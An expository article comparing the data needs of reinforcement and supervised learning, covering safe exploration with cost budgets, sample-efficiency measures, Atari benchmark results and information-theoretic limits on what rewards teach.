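# Why reinforcement learning needs more data than supervised learning, and what that costs when mistakes cause harm

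## Learning from answers and learning from trials

Machine learning is a way to build software that improves from examples or experience, so that a programmer doesn't have to write out every rule. Two of its main branches, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, differ in what the software learns from. In supervised learning, a person or some other source supplies inputs paired with correct outputs, and the software fits a rule that reproduces those outputs and extends to new inputs. For example, a program can learn to read scanned text from thousands of small images, each labelled with the letter it shows. In reinforcement learning, the software acts without being given correct answers. It receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future.

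The computer scientists Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare learning from trials to walking around with a mobile phone in search of reception. The signal bars show how strong the reception is at the current spot but not which way to walk, so the caller has to move to get another reading. A supervised version would give the caller a list of places with their best spots marked.

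Reinforcement learning is attractive when scoring an attempt is easier than producing a good one. In chess, for example, few people could choose master-level moves, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who won.

### One robot, two ways to teach it

In a small invented task, a robot arm has to open a latch by making five moves in a row. Each move has four options (push, pull, lift or turn), exactly one of which is right, and the latch opens only if all five moves are right. Every attempt runs to the fifth move, even if an earlier move was wrong.

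A supervised learner is given the right answers. An engineer guides the arm through the sequence once and records five labelled examples, each pairing a situation with the right option. Wherever the learner's guess differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts the rule to bring the guess closer to the label.

A reinforcement learner makes five moves on the latch and then learns only whether it opened. A failure doesn't show which moves were wrong or what the right ones would have been. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences works, so even a task this small can take many attempts.

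Reinforcement learning has standard terms for the parts of this robot's task. The *environment* is whatever the learner acts on, here the latch. The *state* is the situation in which the arm has to choose, here the list of moves it has made so far. An *action* is one of the four options, and an *interaction* (or transition) is one action together with the environment's response. The *reward* is 0 after each of the first four moves; after the fifth it is 1 if the latch is open and 0 if not. An *episode* is one complete attempt, here five interactions, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so either 1 or 0. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the learner uses to choose an action in each state. An untrained policy might choose each option with probability one quarter.

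Researchers collect these pieces into a single object, the Markov decision process:

(S, A, P, r)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, usually without knowing P.

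Many texts, including *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), add a fifth item, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. For tasks of known, fixed length, such as the latch, γ can be 1, which makes the return the sum of the rewards.

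The engineer who guided the arm through its five moves was already using a method between the two branches. This method, imitation learning, is supervised learning of a policy from recorded expert behaviour. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) says that a human expert can give feedback by scoring behaviour, as in reinforcement learning, or by demonstrating it, as in imitation learning. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, training makes the policy more likely to choose the action the expert took, and nobody has to write a reward function.

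Its weak spot is the set of situations the expert never got into. Barto and Dietterich describe a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good human driver. Suppose it copies the driver correctly 99.99% of the time. Sooner or later it makes a small error and the right wheels leave the road. The recordings contain no such state, because the driver never made that mistake, so the program has nothing to go on and may well crash. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, draws the general conclusion that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts; that depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet. (The same survey reports tasks that human demonstrations solved and the competing reinforcement learning methods did not, so imitation is not merely the cheap substitute.)

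### How trials become a policy

Reinforcement learning methods differ in what they extract from an episode. A policy gradient method works on the policy directly. It lets the policy run, compares each episode's return with a baseline such as the average return, and makes the actions from better-than-average episodes more likely and the others less likely. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, the adjustment to the policy's parameters is proportional to

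(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where R is the return of the episode, b the baseline, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) the direction in which to move the parameters so that the action taken at step t becomes more probable. When the arm happens to open the latch, all five of its moves gain probability together.

Value learning is less direct. The learner estimates the return it can expect from taking each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a), and picks the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, each interaction moves Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next state. After a first success, the right fifth move has a value above zero. On a later visit, some of that value passes to the fourth move that leads there, and so on back to the first.

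The cost of training depends a good deal on whether a method can reuse old data. On-policy methods learn only from interactions that the current policy produced. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that these methods, including the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), discard their data after each update. They do so because episodes from an old policy show how well that policy performs, while a policy gradient must be estimated for the current one. Reweighting the old episodes can correct for the mismatch. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, can learn from interactions that another policy produced. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that only off-policy methods can learn from a database of stored episodes. It also warns that Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it always takes the maximum over its own uncertain estimates.

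Offline reinforcement learning takes data reuse to its limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines it as learning exclusively from a fixed dataset. Researchers use it in fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where new interactions are expensive or dangerous.

All the methods so far can be model-free, meaning the learner finds out which actions bring reward without predicting what the environment will do. A model-based learner also learns to predict the environment. Each interaction is a labelled example of what follows from action a in state s, so the learner can fit P and r by ordinary supervised learning, then plan or practise with its own predictions instead of the real latch. In the early 2000s, Barto and Dietterich judged that model-based methods typically need the fewest exploratory interactions but scale poorly to very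 large problems.

### Reward and cost

Now suppose that one of the wrong options at the third move bends the latch, whatever the arm did before, and somebody has to fit a new one. The reward for that episode is 0, the same as for an episode in which the arm failed without damaging anything.

Research on safe reinforcement learning therefore often adds a second signal, the *cost*, which marks unsafe interactions separately from the reward. For the latch, the cost would be 1 when it bends and 0 otherwise. *ActSafe* (2024) describes a robot that earns more reward the closer it gets to its target and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. The test environments in *CRAX* (2026) attach costs to breaking a speed limit, leaving a permitted region or touching the ground with a restricted limb. Some of these costs grow the further a robot strays into a hazard.

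An alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward and keep one signal, but the best policy may then still be unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly, even after the fines. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind that release, adds two objections. A designer cannot check before training which size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the learner becomes unsafe, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing. Even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not require the policies during training to be safe.

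Their preferred formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, in which the designer chooses an acceptable outcome and leaves the trade-off to the algorithm. It is a Markov decision process with a cost function c and a cost budget B, the largest expected cost per episode that the designer allows:

maximise E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at or below the budget. With a budget of 0.01, the arm may bend at most one latch per hundred attempts on average. The untrained policy, which picks at random, bends a latch in one in four attempts.

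The E in the constraint stands for an average over episodes. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet the budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. For example, a policy with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the next one satisfies a budget of 1. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a cost of 100 represents.

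A second problem is that the constraint applies to the expected cost under the true behaviour of the environment, which the learner does not know at the start. This is the case in the set-up of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and in most real problems. The formula defines which policies are acceptable, but it does not provide a way to find one without trying some unacceptable ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this about the CMDP framework they recommend.

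### How many trials, and how many of them do harm

Anyone deciding whether to train a system by trial needs to know how many trials learning will take and how many of them will do harm. More trials give more occasions for harm, but the number of trials does not determine how many are harmful. If a latch cannot bend, for example, a system can try it a million times without harming anyone.

A good final policy does not answer the second question either. Once the arm has learned its five moves, it never bends another latch, so its expected cost is zero. An inspector who tests only the finished arm will find it safe and will not learn about the latches it bent during training.

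Some mistakes are hard to avoid when learning from trials. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't look ideal on present information but help the learner find out about its environment. This is dangerous because the learner doesn't understand the consequences of those actions well. Barto and Dietterich give a more basic reason, which is that a learner starting with no knowledge can't tell which of two options is better without examining the worse one too. How much harm this can cause depends on the learner and the task. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) estimated that a standard deep reinforcement learning agent of its day made around a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a simulated cliff and dying.

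Nothing like this happens in supervised training on a fixed dataset. A network learning to read X-rays will mistake many tumours for healthy tissue early in training. Each error is scored and used to adjust the network slightly. No patient receives the diagnosis, and the next image is the same whatever the network predicted for the last one. Likewise, the steering program that copies a human driver may crash a car after release, but no car moves while it trains. A reinforcement learner on a real road learns that its steering was wrong only after the car has left the road. In such tasks, as Barto and Dietterich put it, "the agent must suffer the consequences of its own mistakes", and people nearby may be harmed too.

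Supervised learning can also involve harm, because gathering the data can be dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) counts harm that arises while accumulating training examples as part of the same problem. Its main case is companies that put experimental cars on public roads, in some cases to record driving data for later models. But whoever or whatever is driving at the time causes that harm, and the network that later trains on the recordings does not add to it by making wrong predictions. The same is true of offline reinforcement learning, which also trains on a finished dataset. Errors during training can cause harm only when a half-trained policy acts in the real world, which some reinforcement learning avoids.

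A simulator prevents this, and Ray and colleagues credited simulators with most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019. They predicted a shift towards training in the real world for tasks where the environment includes people, whose reactions are hard to simulate.

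## How to measure the gap

The data gap is the number of trials a reinforcement learner needs divided by the number of labelled examples a supervised learner needs to do the same task equally well. To measure it, a tester fixes the task and the performance to reach, such as opening a latch in 95% of attempts. The tester then chooses a unit of data and counts everything that went into the result, including discarded practice runs. Finally, the tester repeats the training with several random seeds, because a lucky seed can make a slow method look fast. A seed is the number that fixes a network's starting values and the random choices made during training.

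### Units of data

Testers usually count supervised learning data in labels and reinforcement learning data in interactions or episodes. Language models train on tokens (words or pieces of words), and in ordinary training each token is the label for the text before it. A video frame is one picture from a game or a camera.

The choice of units can change the ratio a lot, even for the same two robot arms. An arm that keeps choosing its five moves at random opens the latch after 1,024 attempts on average, which is 1,024 episodes or 5,120 interactions. The arm that the engineer guided needed one demonstration, or five labels. The ratio is 1,024 if we divide episodes by demonstrations or interactions by labels, but it is 5,120 if we divide interactions by demonstrations and about 205 if we divide episodes by labels.

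Comparisons between Atari experiments can also mislead, because some count data in frames and others in interactions. The learner usually picks an action once every four frames, and the game repeats that action in between. One standard experiment allows 200 million frames, and another allows 100,000 interactions, or 400,000 frames. The first therefore allows 500 times as much data, not the 2,000 times found by dividing 200 million by 100,000.

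For language models the spread is wider still. A model that writes an answer of 1,000 tokens and receives one grade for it has gone through 1,000 interactions but only one episode. (Bits of information would put labels and rewards on a common scale, though they are harder to count.)

### Three ways to summarise a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against the data used so far. Suppose learner A fails at the latch for 100 episodes, then reaches a pass rate of 60% and never improves. (The pass rate is the probability that the current policy succeeds.) Learner B fails for 400 episodes and then stays at 90%. Which of them learns faster depends on the measure:

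| Measure | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to reach a 50% pass rate | 100 | 400 |
| Episodes to reach an 80% pass rate | never | 400 |
| Area under the curve, 1,000 episodes | 540 | 540 |
| Pass rate after 300 episodes | 60% | 0% |
| Pass rate after 1,000 episodes | 60% | 90% |

Samples to a threshold is the measure that fits the ratio most directly. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines the sample efficiency of an algorithm as

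1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task)

Dorner prefers to count the samples a learner needs to reach a threshold score, because a method that needs twice as many samples is half as efficient, while it is unclear whether twice the score means twice the skill. This measure ignores performance beyond the threshold and gives no number for a learner that never reaches it. It is also noisy, since a fluctuating learning curve may cross the threshold early by chance.

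*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares agents in two text-based environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, by recording the first saved version of each agent that tests above a reference success rate. On ALFWorld, its model-based method used 102,000 real steps in total, while a version of the standard algorithm PPO used 150,000 and ended with a lower success rate. The model-based method also needed additional processors during training, which a sample count does not include.

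The area under the curve adds up performance over all of training, so it favours learners that improve early. For the latch, it is the expected number of openings. It doesn't show the shape of the curve, so A and B tie at 540 although B ends up far better. It also depends on when the tester stops, and with 2,000 episodes instead of 1,000, B would be well ahead.

Performance at a fixed data budget is the easiest measure to organise, because every method gets the same amount of data. But it doesn't show how much more data the worse method would have needed to match the better one, and the ranking may change at a different budget. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method's lead over competitors shrinks as the amount of data grows. One remedy is to report results at several budgets. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposes giving the average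 score over the last 100 training episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This average includes failures due to exploration, which a separate test of the finished policy would miss.

### Sample complexity and regret

Theorists use stricter versions of these measures. Let V(π) be the expected return of policy π and V* that of the best policy. After n samples the learner hands over a policy πₙ. Its *sample complexity* is the smallest n for which

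P( V* − V(πₙ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest shortfall the user will tolerate, and δ is the largest tolerated probability of exceeding it. For a supervised learner, the error rate on new examples can replace the shortfall.

Suppose the arm working the latch remembers the right sequence once it finds it, and δ is 5%. The chance that n random attempts all fail is (1023/1024)ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 3,067. This is about three times the average of 1,024, because the definition requires the arm to succeed in at least 95% of runs. An arm that never repeats a failed sequence needs only 973 attempts. The guided arm needs five labels for any δ. Sample complexity therefore depends on the method as well as the task, and "the sample complexity of a task" usually means that of the best possible method.

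*Regret* counts what the learner loses on the way. If πₖ is the policy in episode k, the regret over K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σₖ₌₁ᴷ ( V* − V(πₖ) )

For the latch, V* is 1, so regret is the area above each curve, which is 460 for both A and B after 1,000 episodes. From then on, A loses 0.4 openings per episode and B loses 0.1. A learner that keeps approaching the best policy loses less and less per episode, so its regret grows more slowly than K.

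A method can have low sample complexity but high regret, or the reverse. A clinic comparing two drugs that seem similar keeps sample complexity low by giving each drug to half of its patients, which produces a reliable verdict soonest. If it instead moves patients to whichever drug seems better so far, the verdict takes longer, but regret is lower because fewer patients get the worse drug.

Regret is more relevant than sample complexity to a worried owner, but it only measures lost reward. A failed attempt that bends the latch adds as much regret as a harmless failure if both earn the same reward.

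### What Atari learners have needed

Most of the long-running counts come from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. In February 2015, the journal *Nature* published the deep Q-network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a neural network that received the pixels on the screen. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains how its scores allow comparisons across games:

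100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. Later papers often write 1.0 instead of 100%. Many, including *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), still take their human and random scores from the 2015 paper.

DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which is 38.6 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second (Dorner's paper mistakenly gives this as 38.6 hours). *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* explains that 200 million frames became a convention because later researchers wanted to compare their results with DQN's.

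Dorner found that after 2015 the most ambitious projects used more and more data, up to 90 billion frames per game, or 47.6 years of play, while the amount needed to reach a given score fell. Dorner read from published learning curves how many frames each new method took to match DQN's median score over 57 games, then fitted an exponential curve to the best result at each date. By this estimate, sample efficiency doubled about every 11 months. Other reference scores gave estimates of 10 to 18 months. For simulated robots, the estimated doubling time ranged from 5 to 24 months when the learner received the robot's exact state, and from 4 to 9 months when it worked from images.

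These rates are a weak basis for forecasting. On one simulated walking task, the fitted curve implies that a single sample will be enough within six and a half years, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible. Some of the progress also came from adjusting settings rather than from better ideas. Researchers who retuned Rainbow, a method from 2017, for small amounts of data raised its efficiency more than tenfold. Dorner also found no improvement in 2020 on the full set of 57 games, where the record still dated from 2018.

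Since then, much of the work on sample efficiency has used the Atari 100k benchmark, which limits an agent to 100,000 interactions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes them as games that need no advanced exploration or memory. The usual baseline is BBF, the method from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). The table compares it with EfficientZero V2, *DyMoDreamer* (2025) and the method from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A score of 1 is human level.

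| Method | Year | Mean | Median | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.428 | 1.286 | 15 of 26 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.566 | 0.713 | not given |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 1.799 | 1.045 | 14 of 26 |

EfficientZero V2, the 2024 method, has the highest mean and median of the four, but Chen and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. Their own method has a higher median than BBF but a lower mean, which is possible because a few very high scores can raise a mean much more than a median. EfficientZero V2 scores almost 14 times the human score in Breakout and about a thousandth of it in Private Eye. Wang and colleagues call its performance superhuman after two hours of play, which is true of the averages, but the human reference score is higher in 11 of the 26 games.

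Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. On this measure, Feigenbaum and colleagues reported 0.96 in November 2026 for a group of five BBF-style networks, against 0.84 for BBF alone, using about eight times as much computing. Chen and colleagues list BBF at 1.045, but the 0.84 comes from a setting that uses less computing, with two updates per interaction, while BBF does best with eight. The group's 0.96 is therefore evidence of an improvement over BBF at two updates, but it can't be compared directly with 1.045.

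The newer benchmark's budget is 500 times smaller than the one from 2015, but it leaves out 31 of the 57 games, and the methods reach different scores. The difference in budget therefore doesn't mean that learners have become 500 times as efficient.

### What makes a comparison unfair

The best-known comparison is between a teenager, who learns to drive in a few dozen hours, and self-driving systems trained on billions of miles. A LessWrong post on sample efficiency objects that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. It cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish the game instead of less than two. In a smaller related game, removing many of these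 cues made little difference to a reinforcement learner, which had never relied on them.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose views the post discusses, agreed in the comments that the driving comparison is unfair, but disputed that prior experience explains the whole difference. He argued that no existing general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The post's author replied that there was perhaps a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has run either experiment. The teenager's 30 hours fairly measure how much additional practice a person needs, but they don't show how good the brain's learning method is.

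Like the teenager, a pretrained model starts with knowledge from earlier learning. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI systems on the same unfamiliar grid games, with coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects. Reinforcement learners trained from scratch needed orders of magnitude more steps than people to win a level for the first time. Language models that reasoned in text before acting needed about as many steps as people. That count excludes the text the models had trained on, and their instructions included general hints about such games.

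Another limitation of steps to a first win is that they can be counted only for levels a player wins. People solved 75% of the levels, the best language model 65%, and one of the learners trained from scratch 28%. *Tycho* (2026) compares an agent with recordings of human players on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. It deals with this limitation by ranking players by completed levels and using the number of actions only to break ties.

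Researchers also disagree about whether to count practice that happens inside the machine. Some methods need few real interactions because they reuse old data many times or practise in a learned model of the environment. Byrnes accepts that this is useful when data are scarce and computing is plentiful, but considers it irrelevant when comparing algorithms with people. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules, he would still want to know about the other 39,999,900. That is reasonable for judging a learning algorithm, but someone who has to pay for broken latches can leave out imagined attempts, provided they count all the real ones.

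Counts of training data often leave out tuning runs too. A method that learns from 100,000 interactions after 50 tuning runs of the same length has used 5.1 million interactions. Dorner cites OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2. Its developers kept changing the network during the original training, and a rerun with the final network took less than a third as long. Botos and colleagues searched 256 configurations per game for one of their reinforcement learners, and it still learned far more slowly than people.

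Tuning can also bring in human knowledge of the task. In the Atari game Freeway, the player scores only by getting across a road, and random moves will almost certainly never achieve that within the budget. For this game, in which EfficientZero V2 scored zero, *DyMoDreamer* cut the randomness of the agent's choices to one ten-thousandth of its normal value. The fix is sensible, but it depends on someone knowing in advance that random moves won't work.

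Simulated data need a separate column, because adding them to real data would give a total that reflects neither the cost nor the risk. Dorner cites a system that generated a billion frames of a simulated 3D world for $25, while a robot collecting real interactions is slow and can break. According to the LessWrong post, the robotaxi company Waymo has driven about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads and also trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles.

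Using too few seeds can make any of these numbers meaningless. A single training run can't show how much results vary between seeds. Feigenbaum and colleagues used five seeds per game, which helps with averages over many games but not with estimating how often training fails. A method that fails in one run out of five still has about a one-in-three chance of having no failures in five runs.

### Labels and rewards on the same task

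The Atari counts compare reinforcement learners with each other and with people, so they don't measure how much data labels would have saved. For many tasks, nobody has the labels needed to measure that. A tester can use a strong program to supply the right moves as labels, but then the count should include the data used to train that program.

AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning. The LessWrong post estimates that it imitated about 18 years' worth of human games, then played the equivalent of 13,300 years against itself to reach Grandmaster level. The ratio of roughly 700 doesn't measure the gap either, because self-play started from the policy that imitation had trained and took it to a higher level of play.

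A fair test needs a task where the tester has the right answers and can withhold them, such as sorting images into ten classes. The supervised learner gets each image with its correct class. The reinforcement learner gets the same image, names a class, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Both start from the same network with the same initial values and get the same number of tuning runs. The tester trains each with, say, 20 seeds and counts the training images needed to reach 95% accuracy on images neither has seen. The counts are comparable because each training image provides one label for the supervised learner and one complete episode for the reinforcement learner.

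This comparison isolates the effect of replacing answers with scores, but only for tasks that end after one action. In longer tasks, a learner's moves also determine which states it sees next. For the latch task, a tester could separate the two effects by training three learners. The first copies the engineer's recorded moves. The second makes its own moves, and after each one the engineer tells it what the right move would have been. The third also makes its own moves but learns only at the end whether the latch opened. Any difference between the first and second comes from the states they visit, and any difference between the second and third comes from getting a score instead of an answer.

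## Why a trial teaches less than an answer

Information theory gives one explanation of why a score teaches less than an answer, and it predicts the size of the difference. A learner that gave an event probability p gains −log₂ p bits of information on learning that the event happened. The result of a fair coin toss therefore provides one bit, and a less expected event provides more.

At the start of training, each of the robot arm's 1,024 sequences of moves is equally likely to be the one that works. A demonstration by the engineer shows which one it is, which gives log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A successful attempt by the arm also gives 10 bits, but only one random attempt in 1,024 succeeds. A failed attempt rules out only one sequence, which gives about 0.0014 bits. The average attempt therefore gives about 0.011 bits, about 1/900 as much as the demonstration.

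### Counting the bits

The same calculation works for any task with a right answer. If the learner gave the right answer probability p, seeing that answer yields

−log₂ p

bits. If the learner instead tries an answer that has probability p of being right, a pass-or-fail reward yields on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity, the entropy of the reward, adds the bits from a pass and the bits from a failure, each multiplied by how often it happens.

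| Pass rate p | Seeing the answer | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

The top row describes an untrained language model that picks the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Seeing the actual token gives, on average, about 92,000 times as much information as learning whether a random guess was right.

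An answer always gives at least as much information as a reward, because anyone who sees the answer can work out whether the guess was right. The bottom row seems to show the opposite only because its two figures measure different things. The 0.15 bits are what the answer gives when the learner's guess was right, while the 0.47 bits are the reward's average over right and wrong guesses. When a guess with a 90% chance of being right turns out wrong, the failure gives 3.3 bits, and the answer gives at least as much.

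When there are only two possible answers, learning whether a guess was right gives exactly as much information as seeing the right answer, because ruling out one answer reveals the other. Feedback on whether each of a spam filter's guesses was right therefore provides all the information that labels would have. With more options, a failure leaves several of them open. If the arm gives the four options for a move probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, seeing the right one yields 1.75 bits on average, while testing the most likely one yields 1 bit. These averages assume a calibrated learner, one whose 90% guesses are right 90% of the time.

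A post on a personal blog, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, describes a small test of the prediction. A simple network had to memorise one value out of 10, 100 or 500. In one condition it received the value, and in the other it received only feedback on whether its guess was right. The last column below gives the ratio that the formulas predict for a first guess.

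| Possible values | Episodes, value shown | Episodes, right-or-wrong reward | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | 65 | 82 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | 300 | 431 |

The fit is rough, partly because each failure makes the remaining values more likely and the next guess more informative. The post counts every guess as a full bit, which would predict a ratio of only 6.6 for 100 values. This mistake is common, but a pass-or-fail reward yields a full bit only when the pass rate is 50%.

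### How long the pass rate stays low

A reward is nearly as good as an answer once the learner passes about half the time, so it matters how much of training happens before that. A model that starts at a pass rate of 0.00001 has to improve tenfold four times to reach 10%, and then fivefold to reach 50%. If every tenfold improvement takes the same amount of computing, about 85% of the computing is spent below a 10% pass rate, where a reward gives less than half a bit of information.

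People who make this argument assume that each step up in pass rate takes the same amount of computing. They usually cite scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate computing to performance, but those curves describe a model's average prediction error, not its pass rate. Going from 90% to 99% may also take as much computing as all the training before it, in which case a larger share of training happens at high pass rates.

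Long tasks are likely to have low pass rates even when the agent is good at every step. An agent that gets each of 100 necessary steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task in only 0.6% of attempts. A pass-or-fail reward at the end then gives about 0.05 bits of information per attempt on average.

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, raises the starting pass rate a good deal but not for every problem. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, took 1,000 problems from a standard set of training problems in mathematics and let two models attempt each one 50 times. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never solved 34% of them, and the larger one, with 7 billion, never solved 25.8%. (In September 2025 they added a notice that they were investigating an issue in the paper and that its results might change.)

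### What a policy gradient can carry

A policy gradient changes millions or billions of parameters after every batch of attempts, so it may seem to extract more from an episode than one bit. John Schulman, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), sketches a proof that it doesn't. The REINFORCE update is a product of two parts:

G = Adv · D

Adv is the advantage, a single number equal to the return minus the baseline. D is the long list of parameter changes that would make the episode's actions more likely.

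Let F be the unknown reward function, the rule that decides which attempts pass, and let h be everything the learner has seen so far. The policy chose its actions before it saw the reward, so D reveals nothing about F that h did not already contain. Any new information about F must be in Adv. Multiplying Adv by D cannot add any, because no calculation on a message can increase what the message reveals about its source. (Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.) In symbols:

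I(G; F | h) ≤ I(D, Adv; F | h) = I(Adv; F | D, h) ≤ H(Adv)

Here I(X; Y | Z) is the average number of bits that X provides about Y to someone who already knows Z, and H(Adv) is the entropy of the advantage. If the reward is pass or fail and the baseline is fixed, the advantage has two possible values, so its entropy is at most 1 bit. With B possible values, the limit is log₂ B bits. This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If a policy always fails, its advantage never changes, so the entropy is zero and the policy learns nothing.

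Several attempts at the same problem usually yield less than one bit each. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post on researchers' debate about Schulman's claim, considers problems with a single right final answer. K attempts produce at most K different answers, and either one of them is right or none is. That leaves at most K + 1 possibilities, so the whole group yields at most log₂(K + 1) bits, or about 5 bits for 32 attempts.

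Schulman drew a testable prediction from the proof: if training supplies so few bits, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store them. The test used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W of a trained model and learns only a correction:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices, γ is a fixed scale, and the rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, the correction to a whole matrix is one column multiplied by one row.

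Schulman trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. With a suitable learning rate, rank-1 adapters reached the same accuracy as training all the weights. On MATH, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so at one bit per attempt the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. (The limit for groups of attempts would bring the total down to about 50,000 bits.)

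By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes (10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question). At one bit per episode, the rewards would have contributed less than 0.7 megabytes of information in total. In supervised training, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

The adapter result is consistent with the bit count, but also with other explanations. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford student project, compared three kinds of reward on MATH: one per attempt, one per reasoning step, and one per token from a stronger model. If information determined how large an adapter a model needs, the denser rewards should have needed higher ranks, but rank 1 was enough for all three. Rank 1 reached 55.0% with one reward per attempt,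 versus 55.3% for full training, and 42.7% with one reward per token, versus 42.0% for full training.

Gernitis concludes that the information content of the reward doesn't determine the adapter size. The project used a small model, and its test of 100 problems was too noisy to show differences of a few points. Each run lasted only 1,600 episodes, so even the densest reward may not have used the full capacity of a rank-1 adapter. The proof doesn't depend on the adapter experiments, but they support it less strongly than they first appear to.

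### Bits per unit of computing

The philosopher Toby Ord extended the argument from episodes to computing in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). According to the paper, reinforcement learning gives a language model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than pretraining does for the same amount of computing.

In pretraining, Ord says, each token provides at most 16 bits of information, the amount needed to pick one token out of about 100,000. The next token becomes easier to predict as the model improves, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. A rough check supports this estimate, since a model with 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, Ord's figures for GPT-4, has about 3 bits of storage per token.

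For reinforcement learning, Ord assumes one pass-or-fail reward per episode, which provides less than 1 bit of information. An episode takes more than 10,000 tokens when training on long chains of reasoning, and Ord guesses a million for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Even at a full bit per episode, supervised learning's 3 bits per token would be 30,000 times the rate for 10,000-token episodes and 3 million times the rate for million-token episodes. The lower end of the published range fits episodes of a few hundred tokens. The calculation assumes that a token takes the same compute to process in both kinds of training.

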